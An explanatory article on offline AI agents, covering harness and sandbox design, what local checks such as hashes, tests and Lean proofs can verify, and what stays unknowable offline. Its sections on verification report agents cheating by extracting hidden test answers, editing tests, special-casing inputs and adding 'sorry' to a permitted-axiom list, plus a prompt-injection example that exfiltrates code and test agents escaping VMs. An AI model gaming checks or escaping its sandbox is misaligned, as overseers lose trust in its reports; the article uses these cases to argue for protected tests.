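# AI agents that work offline: what they can verify, how they fail, and how to review their work

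## What is an offline agent, and what does it have to work with?

An offline agent is an AI agent whose tools have no network connection. A language model is software that takes in text and produces more text, such as the model behind a chat assistant. An agent combines a language model with a program that lets it work through tasks on a computer by opening and editing files, running other programs and using the results. Developers now leave such agents to work alone for hours.

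Some operators run agents offline because a security rule requires it, others because it is safer, and a few because they have no connection, for example on a train. An offline agent can use only the files on the machine, the programs installed there and what the model retained from its training. It cannot look anything up online, and its tasks may raise questions that no local file can answer. If it runs at night, there is also nobody to ask.

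### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a failing test. A program combines general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text that requests an action, such as running the test suite. The program runs the tests, appends their output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the error text, so the model may next call a tool to read a source file, then one to edit it, then one to run the tests again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

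Bolin's example of such a closing message is a report that the agent has added a file the user asked for. The loop ends when the model sends this message, even if the work is unfinished, because nothing in the bare loop checks the message against the disk.

The model does not act on the machine directly. An ordinary program around it, the harness, starts the model, gives it tasks and tools, carries out its tool calls and records what happened. *AI Agents for Air-Gapped Industrial Environments* (Lee, 2026) summarizes this as agent = model + harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also separates the harness from the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which commands run) and from the session (an append-only log of events). In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string. The two can therefore run in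 different locations. If the sandbox crashes, the model receives an error message and the session log survives.

The prompt grows with every pass through the loop because it includes the whole history. The context window limits how long it can get. This is the most text a model can handle in one call, including its own output, and it is measured in tokens (roughly, word fragments). A task with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. Anthropic describes such steps as irreversible decisions about what to keep, and notes that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Late in an eight-hour run, the agent's account of its early work may well be a summary of a summary.

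A long job therefore needs memory outside the context window. This is usually a task queue, which is a stored list of tasks with a status for each. The agent takes one task at a time. Anthropic tried a version in which one agent split a product specification into a task list and another built the features one by one, leaving files for the next session to use.

### Three arrangements that people call offline

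For checking an agent's work, it is useful to define an agent as offline if its tools cannot reach any network while it works, regardless of where the model runs. Three rather different arrangements fit this definition.

An isolated machine holds both the model and the tools. Lee, a software engineer in aerospace, writes about carmakers, shipbuilders and financial firms that keep air-gapped networks, which have no link to the outside. These organisations can't use GPT, Claude or Gemini there because their makers offer them as online services. They have to run either an on-premise commercial model or an open-weight one, whose trained parameters they can download and keep. Lee suggests the lighter Gemma and Qwen models for manufacturers with cautious budgets. The agent has the local files, the installed programs and perhaps an internal store of software packages, but its model is usually weaker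 than the one it would have elsewhere.

An agent can also combine a hosted model with an offline sandbox. The model runs in the provider's data centre and the harness reaches it over the internet, but the commands the model requests run in an environment with no network access. This agent can use the strongest model on the market. Calling it "offline" is slightly misleading, because the harness sends the output of every tool call to the provider in the next prompt. The agent stops working if the connection to the provider fails.

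The sandbox may also not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Codex also has a web search tool. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An agent with that tool can read pages of uncertain age even when its shell has no network access. An operator who wants a strictly offline agent has to switch the search off.

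The third arrangement is a device with an intermittent connection. For example, goose (2025), the blog of an open-source agent of the same name, describes a laptop user's shell function that passes any mistyped command to the agent to interpret. The function kept working on the train because it used a downloaded model, whereas a hosted model would have failed when the connection dropped in a tunnel. Such a device holds whatever it last downloaded, which may be an hour old for one file and a month old for another. The agent can set a question aside until the connection returns.

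Many agents are only partly offline. According to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), its coding agent can reach only a list of approved hosts by default, and it adds a warning to its proposed code change when the firewall has blocked a request. Such an agent may be able to look up a package version but nothing else.

A restriction can be configured without being in force. On GitLab's agent platform, the sandbox needs certain components and privileges in the job that runs the agent. If they are missing, the agent runs without the sandbox, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes the job fail instead, though it cannot guarantee isolation when a project uses its own container image.

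### Codex cloud: setup online, work offline

OpenAI's Codex cloud is the clearest commercial case of a hosted model with an offline sandbox. OpenAI calls the design a two-phase runtime model, and its *Cloud environments* describes the steps. Codex first creates a container, an isolated software environment, and copies the code repository into it at a chosen branch or commit. It then runs a setup script, with internet access, to install the packages the project depends on. Next, it applies the setting for the agent's internet access, which is off by default. The agent then starts its loop of commands, edits and checks. It looks up the project's own test commands in a file in the repository, if there is one. When it finishes, it presents an answer and a list of the changes to each file.

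Codex makes secrets, such as passwords and access keys, available only during setup and removes them before the agent phase begins. A test that logs in to a protected service would therefore fail, even if the service ran inside the container, unless the operator had supplied the password in some other way. Codex also keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours to save time. A task that starts at 22:00 may therefore use packages that the setup script fetched at 10:00 that morning, unless the operator has added a maintenance script to refresh them.

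Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025) reports that OpenAI added optional internet access to Codex's agent phase on 3 June 2025. It was off by default, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of complex trade-offs. OpenAI relaunched the product in September 2026. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) describes environments that a team prepares once and reuses, and Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that the agent can now operate a browser and a desktop and reach private databases through the networking service Tailscale. OpenAI's documentation of the offline default predates the relaunch, so anyone who relies on that default should check the current setting. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists similar features for its equivalent product, including network access levels, setup scripts and cached environments.

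OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists four risks as reasons to keep access off by default: prompt injection, leaks of code or secrets, the import of malware or vulnerable code, and the use of material with licence restrictions. In prompt injection, text that the agent reads as data contains instructions, and the model follows them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The report looks ordinary and asks the reader to reproduce the fault with a one-line command, but the command sends the latest change in the repository to an outside server. Codex runs it and the attacker receives the data, whereas the upload would fail if the agent were offline.

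Cutting the network gives real but narrow protection, because it only stops the agent from sending anything out. A malicious instruction in a file already on disk still reaches the model, and the agent can still act on it locally by deleting or altering files. The isolation itself may also fail. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models off the live internet, after agents under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It also reports that OpenAI's own test agents then found flaws that let them escape their virtual machines.

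If the setup script misses something, an agent in the offline phase may be unable to test its work. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a developer reports that the agent could not install the project's packages because the installer, pnpm, was missing and the attempt to fetch it from the public registry ended in a connection error. Without the packages, the agent could not run Jest, the test runner, which was its only means of testing its change. The agent noted the network problem and said it would try Jest anyway. An agent in that state can still edit code, and its untested edits look the same as tested ones.

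Other users in the thread recommend installing everything in the setup script. One of them ends his script by printing the version number of the program he has just installed, an easy way to notice a missing program while the network is still available. Lee saw a related problem in closed industrial networks, where agents keep trying to download packages and call outside services, wasting time and tokens. He states in the agent's standing instructions that the network is isolated, that external installs will fail, and that the agent should use internal repositories and the programs already present. This is one engineer's experience, without measurements, but it fits what the forum users ran into.

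### goose and Ollama: everything on one desk

*Running goose fully offline on a DGX Spark* (Pathak, 2026) describes the isolated-machine arrangement on an NVIDIA desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The harness was goose, and the model was a Qwen model that takes up 23 GB on disk, served by Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models. Pathak first tested whether the model could produce a proper tool call, since a model that only chats cannot drive an agent. He then asked goose to write and run a script that prints the first 20 prime numbers, which it did correctly in 3 minutes 48 seconds.

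Pathak listed Ollama's open connections while the model was responding, to show that nothing had gone to the cloud. All of them began and ended on the machine itself. This is good evidence that the model ran locally, but weaker evidence that the tools stayed offline, because the list covered only Ollama's connections and the machine still had a live network link, which Pathak was using to control it. A shell command from goose could have used that link. The setup is almost the reverse of Codex cloud, since the model is local and the tools are offline only once somebody disconnects the machine or blocks the traffic.

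The configuration is also worth checking, because goose's setup screen offers cloud services first, and the address field that points to the local Ollama program can also point to ollama.com, as Ollama's documentation shows. *Private by Default* (Abati, 2026) describes a newer option that runs the model inside goose, without a separate program. This option also requires downloading the model before going offline.

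One small task, run once, is little evidence of how an agent would handle a night's work. Pathak openly says he found the local agent dependable on well-scoped jobs but shaky on long chains of autonomous steps. His admission is more credible because he made it on the website of the foundation that hosts goose.

### Forty tasks between 22:00 and 06:00

A small company might leave an offline agent a queue of 40 tasks at 22:00 and collect the results at 06:00, with nobody awake in between. The agent would have an average of 12 minutes per task. Pathak's machine would take about two and a half hours to run 40 jobs the size of his prime-number script, but real jobs are bigger.

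The agent also has nobody to answer its questions. On a laptop with its usual settings, Codex stops and asks for approval before running a command that needs the network or making an edit outside its working directory. A request made at 02:00 would go unanswered until morning. If the operator turns off approval requests, Codex makes what OpenAI calls "a best effort within the constraints" of its settings.

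Each task in the queue is a line of text with a status. There are five kinds of task, and they differ a good deal in how much of what the agent needs is on the disk.

- (A) Fix a failing test in a code repository. The code, the test and the error output are all there, provided that somebody installed the test runner.
- (B) Reconcile an invoice file with a ledger. The agent has both files and can add up the columns. It does not have the supplier who could explain a difference.
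- (C) Upgrade a library because of a security flaw. The new version has to be on the machine already, and the notice that says which version is safe is only as recent as the last download.
- (D) Delete old backups because a note says that the owner agreed. The agent has the note, the backups and permission to delete them. The owner is asleep.
- (E) Summarise a batch of customer complaints and prepare a reply to send. The complaints are on disk. The reply cannot go out before the network is back, so the agent's part ends with a draft.

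## What can an agent verify from local files alone?

An offline agent can check its work using what is already on the machine, for example by comparing files, adding up columns or running programs. These checks range from very weak to very strong. Reading a file back shows almost nothing about whether its contents are correct, while a formal proof checker can confirm that a mathematical claim holds in every case. Coding agents rely mostly on test suites, which fall between these extremes and are weaker than they appear.

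### Files, hashes and signatures

The narrowest check is to read a file back after writing it. If an agent saves a report and finds the same text when it opens the file, the write worked, though the report's content may still be entirely wrong. This check can catch an incomplete file left by a full disk or a crash. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a harness that writes its records to a temporary file and renames the file only once it is complete, so a crash leaves the old version in place.

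A hash allows the same comparison without a second copy. It is a short string computed from the bytes of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. If the ledger has the same hash at 05:00 as at 22:00, nobody has altered it in between, though it may already have been wrong at 22:00. The operator has to store the earlier hash where the agent can't change it, since a program that can rewrite both the ledger and the hash can make them match. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a paper on machine-made proofs in algebra, treats hashes of stored results as bookkeeping and counts a theorem only when the proof checker has accepted it.

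A digital signature helps show where a file came from. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The public key must be on the machine before the run and come from a source the operator trusts. It then serves as a trust root, which is a key, hash or file fixed in advance that the agent uses to check other things. A key that arrived in the same download as the file can't confirm the file's origin, because an attacker could have replaced both. For the library upgrade in task C, a valid signature shows that the package came from its maker unaltered. The maker may still have shipped a bug, or may have withdrawn the key since the machine was last online.

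### Formats, totals and exit codes

Format rules check only the form of a file's contents, such as whether each month is between 1 and 12 and each invoice number occurs only once. They don't catch a wrong value that has the right form, such as an invoice dated 3 May that should be dated 5 March.

Checking totals that must balance catches more errors, because each total depends on many entries. Suppose that in task B the invoices add up to €48,310 and the ledger shows €48,130. The €180 difference proves that the two files disagree, and because it is divisible by 9, it suggests that somebody swapped two digits. A line-by-line comparison will find the row, but it can't show which file has the right figure. Totals can also agree by accident, for example when the ledger omits one €500 invoice and includes another €500 invoice twice. A line-by-line comparison catches that too, but not an invoice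 that is missing from both files.

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which any harness can read. By convention, zero means success. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge machine-made bug fixes, points out that the code is informative only if it reflects what the tests were meant to establish. A test runner that skips the one relevant test can still return zero. The review recommends keeping the logs and the name and result of every test that ran. It describes an older evaluation of fixes to the PHP interpreter in which the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. In another evaluation, researchers repaired the program that read the test logs, and the verdict on 79 patches changed without any new tests.

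A compiler translates source code into a program that the machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker confirms that each operation receives the kind of value it expects, such as a number where the code does arithmetic. It checks every path through the code, within the limits of its type rules, so a pass rules out a whole class of errors for all inputs. Neither tool checks whether the code does the right calculation, so a function that subtracts sales tax when it should add it passes both.

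### Passing bad work and rejecting good work

A check can make two errors: it can pass bad work, and it can reject good work. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes τ for the share of correct results that a check accepts and f for the share of wrong results that it accepts. If p is the share of results that are right before the check, then the share of accepted results that are right is

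$$\frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 80% of an agent's results are right, and the check passes all of the right results and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, 80 right ones and 2 wrong ones pass. About 2.4% of the results that pass are therefore wrong, compared with 20% of all results before the check.

The figure depends on how the agent uses the check. Agents commonly retry after a failure, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that retrying cannot lower the chance that a wrong answer gets through, however much computing time the agent uses. The table shows the average result of one night's work on a queue of 40 tasks, 32 of which the agent can solve and 8 of which it can never solve.

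| How the check works | Right results that pass | Wrong results that pass | Wrong share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, as above | 32 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| One attempt, but the check also rejects 30% of right results | 22.4 | 0.8 | 3.4% |
| Up to ten attempts per task | 32 | 5.2 | 14% |

The last row uses the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes the check, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, so an agent that keeps producing the same wrong answer would get it accepted less often. Still, if an operator allows ten retries, the check is far less reliable than you would expect from the 2.4%.

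When an agent works unattended, accepting bad work is worse than rejecting good work. Deng argues that a wrongly rejected result only stalls the run, which a person can fix in the morning, while a wrongly accepted one goes on to whoever uses it next. He proves that his system never reports a false success if its checks never pass bad work and together cover the whole goal. The proof is sound, but both conditions are hard to meet. In one of his trials, a weak model had to write code that rejected several kinds of unsafe file path. The model reduced these requirements to one check for a single error, then wrote one line of code that passed it.

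### Why test suites are weaker than they look

A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A pass proves that the code behaved as expected on those inputs. Wu and colleagues call a patch that passes the tests "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that meets the actual requirement.

The best evidence on the difference comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects on which AI companies once compared their coding agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The patches came from 30 leading agents, and about one in five (2,184) failed the harder tests. In one problem from the web framework Django, the code had to give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already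 text, so 25 patches passed without converting it. They failed when the password was a number.

The one-in-five figure is somewhat uncertain because harder tests can be unfair. Wu and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on details of the reference solution. The team revised or removed those tests before the main run but may have missed a few.

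Unfair tests are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had not solved consistently, the 59.4% figure does not apply to the full benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

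OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This audit also found lenient tests. In 9.4% of tasks, the engineers said the main fault was tests that barely covered the requested feature. Experts had screened SWE-bench Verified before its release, and a small company's own test suite has probably had less scrutiny.

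Tests that the agent writes for itself are weaker still. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents mostly test the expected case and check too little of the result, so their tests often pass on deliberately broken code. Agents also tend to use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. An offline agent has more reason to use mocks because it can't reach the real service. If a mock doesn't match the real service, a test can pass on code that would fail in actual use.

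Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that measures the effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced 229 patches that passed machine-written tests, but 50 of these failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model could keep revising against the visible tests, 251 patches passed them and 64 of these failed the hidden ones. Revision therefore added a net 8 patches that passed the hidden tests and 14 that failed them. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with 9 more that passed and 13 more that failed.

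### Recomputing a result by a second method

An agent can also check a result by calculating it a second way. It might add up invoices with a script and then with a spreadsheet, or run two versions of a function on the same inputs. Matching results are good evidence only if the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, such as reading the wrong column.

Disagreement between two patches can be hard to interpret. In an audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, researchers compared 877 plausible patches with the developers' fixes and found suspicious differences in behaviour in 260. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the input that produced the difference.

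An offline agent fixing a new bug has no developer's fix to compare with. It can write a second solution itself, but that solution would rely on the same understanding of the task. The old version of the code is a better reference, at least for everything the fix should leave unchanged.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a program for checking proofs. A person or a model writes the proof as code, and a small core called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Testing a sorting function on five lists checks only those five, whereas a proof that the function sorts correctly covers every list. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration, says that a Lean proof deserves trust if the kernel is correct, but that Lean offers no protection against errors in how the statement being proved was written.

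A Lean file can compile even when its proof relies on axioms the user added or when the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, as *AXLE* (2026) explains. A strict check has to reject both. The rules in *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, are a good model. The statement must stay exactly as given, the proof may use only three standard axioms, and a separate program replays the finished proof.

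The kernel itself has had faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the cause was a kernel bug, which they fixed an hour after receiving a small example. Lean's release notes (2026) say that an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and that a single proof could exploit both. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue checkmarks beside a nonsense proof that exploited a fault outside the kernel.

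An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger a bug that lets Lean accept a false statement, but an agent that searches for anything the checker will accept might find one. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent turned one Lean bug into two separate ways of proving a falsehood. An offline machine keeps the version of Lean it had when it was disconnected, so the operator should update Lean and install a second checker before taking the machine offline.

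Badly written formal statements are the more common problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a run in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof, through a shortcut in a definition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found 399 proven defects in published collections of Lean problems. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers unattended, reviews and fingerprints each statement before an agent starts on the proof, so that a later step can't weaken the statement unnoticed. Somebody still has to judge whether the statement matches the paper. Most office work has no formal statement.

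### Why the agent must not be able to edit its tests

So far the errors have been accidents. An agent can also get a pass by tampering with the check or by exploiting it.

METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, counted in the time a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden tests, and in another the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

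If METR counts those attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. One problem is that only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. But the gap between 11 and 270 hours comes entirely from whether passing a test counts as success.

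Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests to contradict the task description and told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which they had changed one expected value, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. These were 2025 models and the tests were wrong on purpose, but an outdated test in a company's repository would put an agent in the same position.

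Strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short programming puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but reduced honest performance somewhat. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved honest performance, but agents could still write code tailored to the tests.

Proof checkers need the same protection. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a Lean project in May 2026. A check was failing because one proof still contained `sorry`. The agent added `sorry` to the check's list of permitted axioms, while the kernel itself worked correctly throughout. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later.

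The agent must therefore be unable to edit the tests used to judge its work. The operator should keep the copy of the tests that determines the result, along with its settings and test runner, where the agent's tools cannot write, and the harness should run that copy after the agent finishes. The agent can work with its own copy. A few extra tests that it never sees will catch code tailored to the visible ones. The gates in a task queue need the same protection.

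### Tasks A and B

In task A, the agent should run the failing test and record the failure before it changes anything because, as *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) explains, a test that already passes on the old code does not guard the fix. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), only 8.7% of the agent patches that edited tests came with a recorded run that failed before the fix and passed after it.

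The agent then edits the code and runs the type checker and the full test suite, in case the fix has broken something else. When the agent finishes, the harness runs the protected copy of the tests. If everything passes, the bug that the test describes is gone and the behaviour that the other tests cover is intact. The fix may still be wrong for untested inputs. And if the original test expects the wrong value, a correct fix will fail it.

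In task B, the harness hashes the invoice file and the ledger before and after the run to confirm that the agent did not alter either. The agent writes its matches to a third file. A short program then confirms that each invoice appears in that file exactly once, as matched or unmatched, and that the totals agree to the cent once the listed differences are included. A second program can recompute the totals from the original files.

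The agent could also make the books balance by adding an "adjustment" of €180, just as a coding agent could edit a failing test to make it pass. The program should therefore reject any entry that has no counterpart in the source files. The €180 then stays on the list of differences until somebody asks the supplier about it.

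## What can it not verify without a connection?

No program on the machine can determine why the invoice and the ledger differ by €180 in task B. The supplier may have mistyped the invoice, or the company's bookkeeper may have mistyped the ledger. Either mistake would leave the same two files on disk, so any script that reads them would return the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. A more capable model could not resolve this either, because it would have the same files.

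### Identical files, different worlds

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, put this argument in exact terms. They wrote about networks of computers, but their definitions fit an offline agent well. A computer's view is whatever it retains of the things it started with and has observed since. Two states of the world are indistinguishable to the computer if it has the same view in both. It knows a fact only if the fact holds in every state that it can't distinguish from the actual one. In symbols, if v(s) is the agent's view in state s, then

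$$K\varphi \text{ holds in } s \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every } s' \text{ with } v(s') = v(s)$$

This definition counts anything that follows from the view as known, however hard the deduction, so it assumes the agent has unlimited intelligence and computing time. If a fact fails this test, no model can deduce it from that view.

An offline agent's view consists of the files, the installed programs, the clock reading and whatever the model retained from training. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) states that a process must produce the same output in all histories that give it the same view, even when those histories call for different behaviour. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a coin toss on the machine gives no information about who mistyped the figure.

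The argument applies only where the files would be identical whether the claim is true or false, and often they wouldn't be. If the supplier sent a corrected invoice at 21:00 and it is in the mail folder, the agent can find it. So before giving up on a claim, the agent should consider which files on the machine would look different if the claim were false, and open any that would.

Prior knowledge can also make one state more probable than another. Indistinguishability alone gives no probabilities. As *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) points out, they have to come from assumptions about whole sets of possible executions. For two explanations A and B, Bayes' rule gives

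$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{files})}{P(B \mid \text{files})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{files} \mid A)}{P(\text{files} \mid B)}$$

If both explanations are equally likely to produce these files, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were before the agent read anything. Suppose the bookkeeper is responsible for three out of four such mistakes. The agent can then reasonably report a 75% chance that the ledger is wrong. If it changes the ledger every time, it will be wrong in one case out of four, and nothing on disk will show which cases those are.

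### Freshness: new versions, new flaws and revoked keys

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, and a signature can help show where it came from. Neither shows whether a stored fact is still true. Task C depends on facts that can go out of date, including which version of the library is newest, which flaws researchers have published and which certificates are still valid. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain name. Its issuer can publish a notice revoking it before it expires, for example if the key is stolen. A machine that never receives the notice will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key.

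The files on one machine can also differ in age. According to OpenAI, Codex checks out the task's current branch when it resumes a cached container. The agent may therefore be working on current code with packages that were installed hours earlier.

The best-developed treatment of the problem is The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates. The publisher signs metadata listing the available files and their hashes, and the user's computer checks the signatures before installing anything. Signatures don't stop what the specification calls a freeze attack, in which an attacker who controls the connection answers every request for updates with the same old metadata. The signatures are valid, so the computer accepts the metadata, finds nothing new, and keeps running a version with a known flaw.

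The defence against a freeze attack is an expiry date in each metadata file, which the computer compares with its clock. Short expiry dates would be best, but they require frequent signing, and the specification forbids automated signing with the keys that users ultimately trust for installable files. The specification solves this with a small extra file, the timestamp, which an automated process signs repeatedly with a less sensitive key. The timestamp contains the hash of the snapshot, a file that lists the current versions of the metadata. A working repository renews the timestamp even in a week without releases, so the computer can mistake a freeze attack for a quiet week only until the timestamp expires. It then aborts the update and reports a possible attack.

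Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives example expiry periods of 10 days for the timestamp file and 26 weeks for the other files. With these settings, a computer can unknowingly rely on information up to 10 days old, and a flaw published the day after signing may go unnoticed until the expiry date passes. Suppose researchers publish an average of two new flaws a year in some library, at random times. The chance of at least one in 10 days is 1 − e^(−2×10/365), or about 5%. Over 26 weeks it is 63%.

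Being offline has the same effect on a machine as a freeze attack, even when there is no attacker. After three weeks offline, a 10-day timestamp has expired, so the agent can tell that its information is too old but not whether anything has changed. The computer can still refuse metadata with a lower version number than the metadata it already holds, so an attacker can't move it back to an older list. If an operator sets a longer expiry date so that the checks pass again, this removes the warning without updating the information.

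### Whether a payment arrived

A file on the machine may show that the company sent a payment at 21:50, but not that the money arrived. Halpern and Moses discuss a well-known puzzle about unreliable messages. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a plan, but will not attack without knowing that B received it. B sends an acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether A received it. No number of messages is enough. Whoever sends the last one must be willing to attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the plan would have to work without that message too. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages are left.

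The payer's problem is easier because one acknowledgement is enough to tell the payer that the money arrived. But the acknowledgement has to reach the machine before the connection ends. Otherwise, the machine's outgoing record is the same whether the bank completed the payment or rejected it. Even a stored confirmation from 21:55 only describes the account at that time, and the bank may have reversed the payment since.

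Suppose that in task E a customer complains that a €60 refund never came, and the ledger shows that the company sent it on 28 November. The agent can verify the sentence "Our records show that we sent your refund on 28 November", but not "You have received your refund", because it can't see the customer's bank account.

### Whether the owner agreed

In task D the agent finds a text file that reads "Old backups can go, owner agreed, 3 November". Anyone who can write to that folder could have typed it, including the agent during an earlier run. The file's recorded author and date are weak evidence because the same people can usually change them. The file could look the same whether the owner approved the deletion, a colleague guessed that the owner had, or someone forged the note. The agent's permission to delete the backups isn't evidence of the owner's approval either, since it shows only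 what the operating system allows.

A signature on the note would help. If the owner keeps her private key on another device, a valid signature shows that the holder of that key approved those exact words. That rules out a colleague's guess and most forgeries. But someone may have stolen the key, and "old backups" may not mean the four files the agent selected. The signature also can't show whether the owner has since changed her mind, because a withdrawal would be a new message, which can't reach the machine while it is offline.

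The Update Framework has the same problem when one key holder delegates trust to another. The first holder can revoke that trust at any time by signing new metadata that leaves the second one out, but a computer that doesn't receive the new metadata keeps trusting the second holder until the old metadata expires.

A better approval would borrow from this design by listing the exact files by hash, stating the action and expiring soon. For an important deletion, it could require signatures from two people, as The Update Framework allows, so that one stolen key is not enough to authorize it. If the owner signs at 21:00 on 9 December and the approval expires at 06:00, she could change her mind during those nine hours without the agent finding out. The note of 3 November has no expiry date, so she could have changed her mind at any time in the past five weeks.

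### What day it is

An expiry check works only if the computer's clock is right. If the clock is a month slow, metadata that expired last week will pass. In Halpern and Moses's model, a computer can't observe real time directly. It has only a clock reading, which is part of the information available to it.

Signed files can reveal some clock errors. If the newest metadata has a signing date of 1 December and the machine's clock shows 14 October, either that clock or the signer's is wrong. Such files can show that today is no earlier than a certain date, but not how much later it is. A machine that spent a month switched off with a dead clock battery holds the same files as one that restarted a minute ago. An agent can usually trust its clock to measure elapsed time, such as six hours since the start, even when a reading of 04:00 on 10 December is doubtful.

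The model is a poor source for the date because its training data ends at a cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly what year it was, and had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to see whether the next verb was in the past or the future tense. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the model's direct answer in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%.

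An agent can repeat the correct date from its instructions and still write as if the current year were the year of its training cutoff. The evidence for agents is indirect, because the experiment tested verb tenses in 13 base models with at most 20 billion parameters. It would still be sensible to have a program compare dates instead of letting the model judge whether a version is "recent".

Models are also unreliable about their own knowledge cutoff. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic lists January 2025. Operators should look up the cutoff and put it in the instructions.

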